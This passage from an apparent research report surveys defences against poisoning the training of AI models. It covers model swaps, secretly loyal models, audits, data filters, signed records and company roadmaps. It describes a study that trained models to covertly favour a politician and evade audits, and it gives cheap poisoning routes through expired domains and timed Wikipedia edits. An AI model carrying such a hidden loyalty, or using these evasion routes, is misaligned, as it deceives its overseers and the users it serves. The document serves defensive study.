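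They give a lower priority to direct changes to a model's parameters because they expect developers to detect these easily. Setting many parameters to zero is visible in the weights, and adding random noise raises the loss sharply compared with saved checkpoints. But these are crude changes, and careful fine-tuning can be much harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in certain conversations. On ordinary conversations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models stayed below 0.006. This divergence equals the average rise in loss on text that follows the original model's predictions, so a check on the loss would probably miss the change.

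Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. They prefer to defend against this with a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes.

### Who could reach each component

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, since they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They think insiders and terrorist groups are both moderately likely to attack, but expect terrorist groups to succeed less often because they could do little more than poison public data. A misaligned AI could tamper with the training of its successor, though they doubt that current models can do this. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or stolen data.

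Their ranking has no separate entry for constitutions or reward code. The table adds these and places them with the staff who maintain them.

| Attacker | Components within reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Web pages, public datasets, user ratings | Filters, and no say in which data the developer uses |
| Contractor or data vendor | Labels and example conversations | The developer's checks on bought data |
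| Employee | Post-training data, filters, reward code, constitution, model weights | Access limits, logs, risk of prosecution |
| Executive | The same, with authority to override controls | Few people able to refuse |
| AI agent working on training | Whatever its task gives it access to | Limits on that access |

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) identifies company leaders and state actors as the most concerning attackers. It predicts that several states will have covert access to the leading companies by the time AI can automate AI research. It also predicts that attackers will use an automated AI researcher to train the secret loyalty into a model, because the training would be too difficult for one person. If this is right, requiring two people to approve every change will help only if the rule also applies to executives and AI agents.

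Outside attacks can be very cheap. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and other security agencies, describes datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and change what the next developer downloads. An attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Wikipedia is vulnerable because it publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, leaving editors no time to correct them. One analysis estimated that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

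These figures cover only the cost of getting data into a dataset. The datasets in the domain example contain captioned images, and the guidance does not estimate the cost of changing a language model's values.

### Forethought's three levels of security

The research organisation Forethought starts from the protections a company already has. Its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it calls a rough note, sets out three levels of security.

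| Level | Audits the trained model | Prevents replacement of a deployed model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. It argues that at that level, replacing a deployed model could be much easier than poisoning one. An attacker could fine-tune a copy of the model, or just give it different instructions, and deploy it after the original had passed its audit. Better data filters could not stop this attack because it would not touch the training data.

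Forethought argues for recording all training data because an attacker who breaks in could otherwise add examples that bypass every filter. A company with a complete record can filter the data before training and search it later if an audit finds something odd. Forethought expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run, but thinks companies will probably have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because capable AI could speed up the engineering. It considers Plan B more likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

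Forethought would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. It considers Plan C the most dangerous level but gives it the smallest share because stopping replacement is a matter of ordinary computer security, to which machine-learning research can add little.

Forethought orders the threats differently from Banerjee and Aarne, mainly because they consider different attackers. An outsider who can only publish text has to use data poisoning. Someone who controls the deployment system can swap the model and avoid the uncertainty of training, since a swapped model doesn't have to survive later stages. Banerjee and Aarne also identify checksums as a specific defence against swaps, while Forethought warns about companies that have no reliable defence.

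Both views imply that protecting training data is much less useful if a company can't verify which model it is running. This affects what a company should secure first, but not which training component is most sensitive.

### Secret loyalties and the data they need

A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) gives a hostile state and a company executive as possible principals. An ordinary backdoor only has to link a trigger to a response, but a broadly loyal model would have to recognise when it could help its principal, choose what to do and judge whether anyone would notice.

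This suggests that a loyalty needs more training data, because the examples have to cover many situations and show when to do nothing. But a capable model has already learned who a famous politician is and what that person wants, so the data may only have to train it to serve that person's interests. Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoning method could produce either a simple backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on the model's abilities. They cite research in which a model learned a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither. However, they are unsure whether poisoning pretraining data is precise enough to create a sophisticated loyalty.

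Lamerton and Roger tested a narrow version on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The model was supposed to encourage users to act on their extreme views when doing so would help a certain politician. The team used 60,237 synthetic conversations, some showing this behaviour and others showing the model refusing because the user's views were not extreme or a different politician would benefit.

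All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations of the right kind, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where they should have refused. Including refusals in the training data made the loyalty more precise. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model also encouraged users in 22% of conversations without extreme views and in 19% of conversations about other politicians.

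The team also taught the same 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician after a fixed phrase. This backdoor worked every time after training on 896 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000, or 67 times as many. The ratio probably overstates the difference, because the loyalty's training data included the refusals and a different language model wrote its test conversations, whereas the backdoor only required the model to recognise one phrase. But this loyalty was far simpler than one in which the model chooses its own actions, so the result is weak evidence of how much data a broad loyalty would need.

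In other runs, the team added ordinary conversations so that the loyalty data made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total, while the model still saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the relevant conversations, respectively, and these differences are small enough to be chance. As with simple backdoors, extra clean data did little to weaken the loyalty.

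The more poisoned examples an attack needs, the more chances a filter has to catch one. A filter with an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each poisoned example would miss all of a set of 896 about 41% of the time, but would almost never miss all of 40,000. The larger number doesn't help the filter if every example passes inspection for the same reason, as can happen with data carrying a hidden trait.

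Lamerton and Roger also compared checks on the data with checks on the finished model. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset for signs of danger. In the 12.5% mixture, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. The figures were three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. These samples are tiny, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence. Still, one flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

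Questioning the finished models worked much less well. Five techniques found nothing in any of them when the auditor didn't know the politician, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation set off the behaviour. When the auditor was told the politician's name, the best technique still had a detection rate of only 17%. At least for narrow loyalties, this result counts against Forethought's view, from four months earlier, that audits of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models.

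An auditor could instead test for loyalty to one possible principal at a time. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 if all technical insiders are included. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits for each combination they tested. At that rate, if 100 situations might set off a loyalty, testing 25 principals would take 50,000 audits and testing 2,000 would take 4 million. False alarms add to the work. When the auditor's instructions described the loyalty in full, the smallest original model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits.

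### What it costs to check each component

The time a person needs to check a component depends heavily on its size. The table uses Olmo 3's datasets and the length of Claude's constitution. It assumes a person spends one minute on each item and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Component | Size | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | About 35,000 tokens | A few hours |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | 105,000 | 11 months |
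| Preference pairs | 200,000 | 1.7 years |
| SFT conversations | 2.27 million | 19 years |
| Pretraining documents | 3.87 billion | 32,000 years |

A company can easily have two people read every change to its constitution. Reading all the preference pairs would be expensive but possible. The pretraining data is too large for people to read. The main program that calculates a reward may be short enough to read, though its reference answers and tests can be much larger. Nobody can check a reward model by reading its parameters.

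NSA recommends digital signatures for files of any size, to show who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The developer should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign the new version. An append-only log should record each change. If a dataset's database fails its certificate check, training should stop. The guidance applies this to fine-tuning, alignment and human-feedback data, but it is mainly for organisations that use AI rather than companies that train the largest models.

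Signing files takes little work, but a signature shows only where a file came from, not whether its contents are good. The developer who accidentally reversed GPT-2's reward in 2019 could have signed the faulty code. The team could have caught the error before training by scoring a few responses whose correct ranking was obvious. Two reviewers can also miss a problem if an edit looks harmless, such as one that removes the reasons from a constitution.

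Data from another model or company also needs a record of its origin. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each synthetic example, and to be especially careful with data written by the model they are training. The record should also include the prompts and the version of the constitution, because knowing the model alone would not reveal a corrupted constitution. For data bought from vendors, they suggest a chain of custody that the buyer can audit, but say that the methods still need research. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, similarly recommends vetting vendors, tracking the origin of data and keeping every version in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*.

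A developer can sign its copy of web text after downloading it, which protects against later tampering but not against poison that was already on the page. The NSA explains that a crawl of the open web has no trusted original to compare with. The agency suggests trusting content more if it appears on many sites, which forces an attacker to poison more of them, but this could also remove accurate text that appears in only one place.

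Developers therefore rely on filters, and a very good filter may still not be enough. Suppose 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and a filter catches a share $r$ of poisoned documents. On average, an attacker has to submit

$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

documents. This gives 25,000 for a filter that catches 99% and 250,000 for one that catches 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne do the same calculation in tokens for an imaginary model trained on 100 trillion of them. Even with the better filter, the attacker's submissions come to only about 0.0003% of the training data.

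Their calculation assumes that the filter never removes clean text, although they say real filters remove a lot of it. At Olmo 3's average document length, 100 trillion tokens would be about 65 billion documents. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of these, it would flag about 260 clean documents for every poisoned one. People could not check all the flagged documents, so the developer would have to discard them unread or let some poisoned ones through.

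An attacker who knows how the filter works could write only documents that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret and dividing knowledge of them between teams. They admit that this slows the work, could make the filters worse and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. They also suggest planting known bad examples to check that a filter still catches them, which would help reveal accidental faults as well as tampering.

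Recording the training process can take far more storage than recording the data. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the model and other details at every training step, but expect storage to be a serious problem. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving the parameters alone at 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens would take only 400 terabytes at four bytes per token. The harder part of Forethought's proposal is probably making sure that no data enters training unrecorded.

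### What guidance and developers cover now

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services among the parts that attackers could exploit. The centre revised this guidance in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States.

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027. AI would search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. One purpose is to make sure nobody has manipulated the training. The goal covers more than training data, but the roadmap doesn't specify whether the records would be tamper-proof, as Plan A requires.

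Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the tokens its models exchange internally, which caught one harmless fault. A reliable version would address the swaps that worry Forethought, but the prototype doesn't show that the company has reached Plan B.

Anthropic tried checking training data against its constitution and then stopped doing so routinely. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to review a representative sample of post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts that Claude could detect. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a later repeat also found nothing.

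This is some evidence against widespread, obvious errors, but much weaker evidence against a small attack. If 250 of a million examples were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 22% chance of including at least one. Claude might also fail to recognise a poisoned example in the sample, especially if it carried a hidden trait.

Anthropic promises to update its public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. This lets outsiders look for unwelcome changes, but they can't confirm that the company trained the model on the published text. The company also says it may use further guidelines and preference labels without publishing them. Banerjee and Aarne propose a standard for proving to users which constitution a developer used in training.

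Stronger protection could slow research considerably. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their proposals impose "productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them, but they don't estimate how large these taxes are. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models that way soon.
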